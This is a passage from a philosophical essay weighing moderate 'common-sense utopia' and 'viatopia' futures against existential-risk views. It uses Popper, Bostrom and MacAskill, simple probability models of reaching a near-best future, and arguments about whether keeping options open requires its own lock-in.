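Both calculations extend present rates too far into the future to be trusted. AI could also change how much an economy depends on the size of its population long before ten generations have passed. The more serious weakness is that Hanson judges customs by whether they help a culture survive and spread. A custom can fail that test and still make life better, as letting women choose how many children to have plausibly does. Without harsh selection, a society can keep many of the things that the faster-growing groups in the previous example gave up. To last, a moderate future would need enough selection to remove ruinous customs, but not so much that it removes the rest.

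### Permanent mediocrity as a catastrophe

If a society solved all these problems and stayed moderate forever, that might itself be a catastrophe on Bostrom's account of existential risk. Goff (2025) summarises the account's four classes of risk, which include extinction and permanent stagnation. In a stagnant future, civilisation lasts a long time but its technology stays far below what is possible. Another class, flawed realisation, covers civilisations that reach the highest level of technology but use it badly.

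The charge that a permanent common-sense utopia would be a catastrophe comparable to human extinction is easy to understand on a linear view of value. It is harder to accept from the perspective of any particular inhabitant, who has lost nothing and would not see their world as a catastrophe. The charge assumes that it is a loss when possible people never exist, and that any ceiling on value is far above common-sense utopia. A person who rejects either assumption can regard a permanent common-sense utopia as a success.

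Bostrom's definition also requires the loss to be permanent. The linear objection therefore doesn't apply to a society that stays moderate for ten thousand years and then expands, since a delay of that length loses very little value.

### A stage that people can correct

Karl Popper defended this kind of open-ended society in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineers, who start from a blueprint for a whole society, with piecemeal engineers, who look for the most urgent evils and reform one institution at a time. After a small reform, people can see what it did and reverse it if necessary. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused a problem. Carrying out a blueprint also requires a small group with great power, and such a group tends to silence the complaints that would reveal its mistakes.

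Popper's method is good at removing harms that people recognise, but less suited to flaws they can't see, the kind that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to ruin otherwise excellent futures. It also assumes that people can reverse each step, but gradual disempowerment could happen entirely through small reforms, each of which looked like an improvement and made the next harder to refuse.

MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a society that is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody knows what that future would be. Such a society would have very little existential risk, let many moral views flourish, keep a wide range of futures open and make its major decisions through careful reflection. It need not be especially good to live in. Unlike Kelly's protopia, it fails if it never reaches a near-best future.

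A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in each century a moderate society has a 2% chance of moving to a near-best future and a 1% chance of extinction. Eventually one of these will happen, with a two-thirds chance that it is the move to a near-best future. On a linear view, where the moderate centuries count for almost nothing, such a society is worth about 0.67. That is above the threshold of 0.61, so the safety-focused option now beats the upside-focused one, by 0.65 to 0.60, even for someone who thinks a permanent common-sense utopia is nearly worthless. In general, the safety-focused option wins on this view if moving to a near-best future is more than about 1.6 times as likely as extinction.

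The result is sensitive to lock-in. If there is also a 1% chance each century that the society becomes permanently fixed in its current state, its value falls to 0.5 and the upside-focused option ranks higher again. A chance of about 0.3% per century is enough to reverse the ranking.

Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later option value, and it depends on who will be deciding. The option is worth a great deal if later generations are wiser, or at least better informed, but nothing if a dictator or an indifferent AI will make the choice. Another forum commenter argues that nearly all the value people can still influence depends on whether there is a thorough process of reflection about what to do with the future, and on what share of resources follows its conclusions. That seems too confident, since it assumes that a good process would find the right answer and that people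 would rarely find it without one. Still, to be worth waiting in, a moderate stage would have to produce that kind of reflection and get a large share of resources to follow its conclusions.

Viatopia also has the practical disadvantage of being hard to negotiate. A third commenter points out that China, Russia and the United States might agree to avoid ending the world, since that wouldn't commit them to any particular future. Agreeing on how humanity will make its largest decisions is much harder, and a country that tried to impose a procedure on the others would look much like one trying to take over.

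### Does openness need a lock of its own?

A society that keeps its options open can lose them in many ways, and each loss may be irreversible. If the chance of an irreversible loss is 0.1% a year, the society has only a 37% chance of keeping its options open for a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of keeping them open for ten thousand years, it would have to reduce the annual risk to about 1 in 95,000.

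Reducing it that far seems to require rules that nobody can break. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on settling or claiming space, which would prevent an early and permanent division of territory. A single country or company could defeat the ban by launching probes in secret, so someone would need the power to stop any launch anywhere. Whoever had that power could also use it to make the ban permanent, or to be the only one to break it.

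Defenders of openness can answer that rules about how to decide differ from rules about what to decide. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. This restriction binds later generations, but it also keeps them free to change almost everything else. A world constitution could similarly forbid anyone from taking permanent control while leaving other matters open.

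This would still be a lock-in. Few people will regret that it would exclude groups whose values require total control, but it would also favour some of the remaining views over others. Voting helps views with many supporters, while a unanimity rule helps people who prefer the status quo. An AI that enforced the rule would have to interpret it, with the same risk that its concepts would shift. People could fix mistakes in the constitution only if it can be amended, but then its protections may not last.

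A society may be able to stay open without an unbreakable rule. The commenter who raised the shifting concepts recommends *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Both keep adapting, so neither has to be bound forever. Several democracies have lasted for generations this way. But society's power to check the state has always depended on the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could remove that need.

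A balance of this sort can also fail at any time, so it works better as a temporary stage than as a permanent arrangement. If the yearly risk of closure were 0.1%, a society that needed a century to reflect would have a 90% chance of finishing. One that needed ten thousand years would almost certainly fail without stronger guarantees, and the institutions providing those guarantees could become the most likely source of a permanent mistake.
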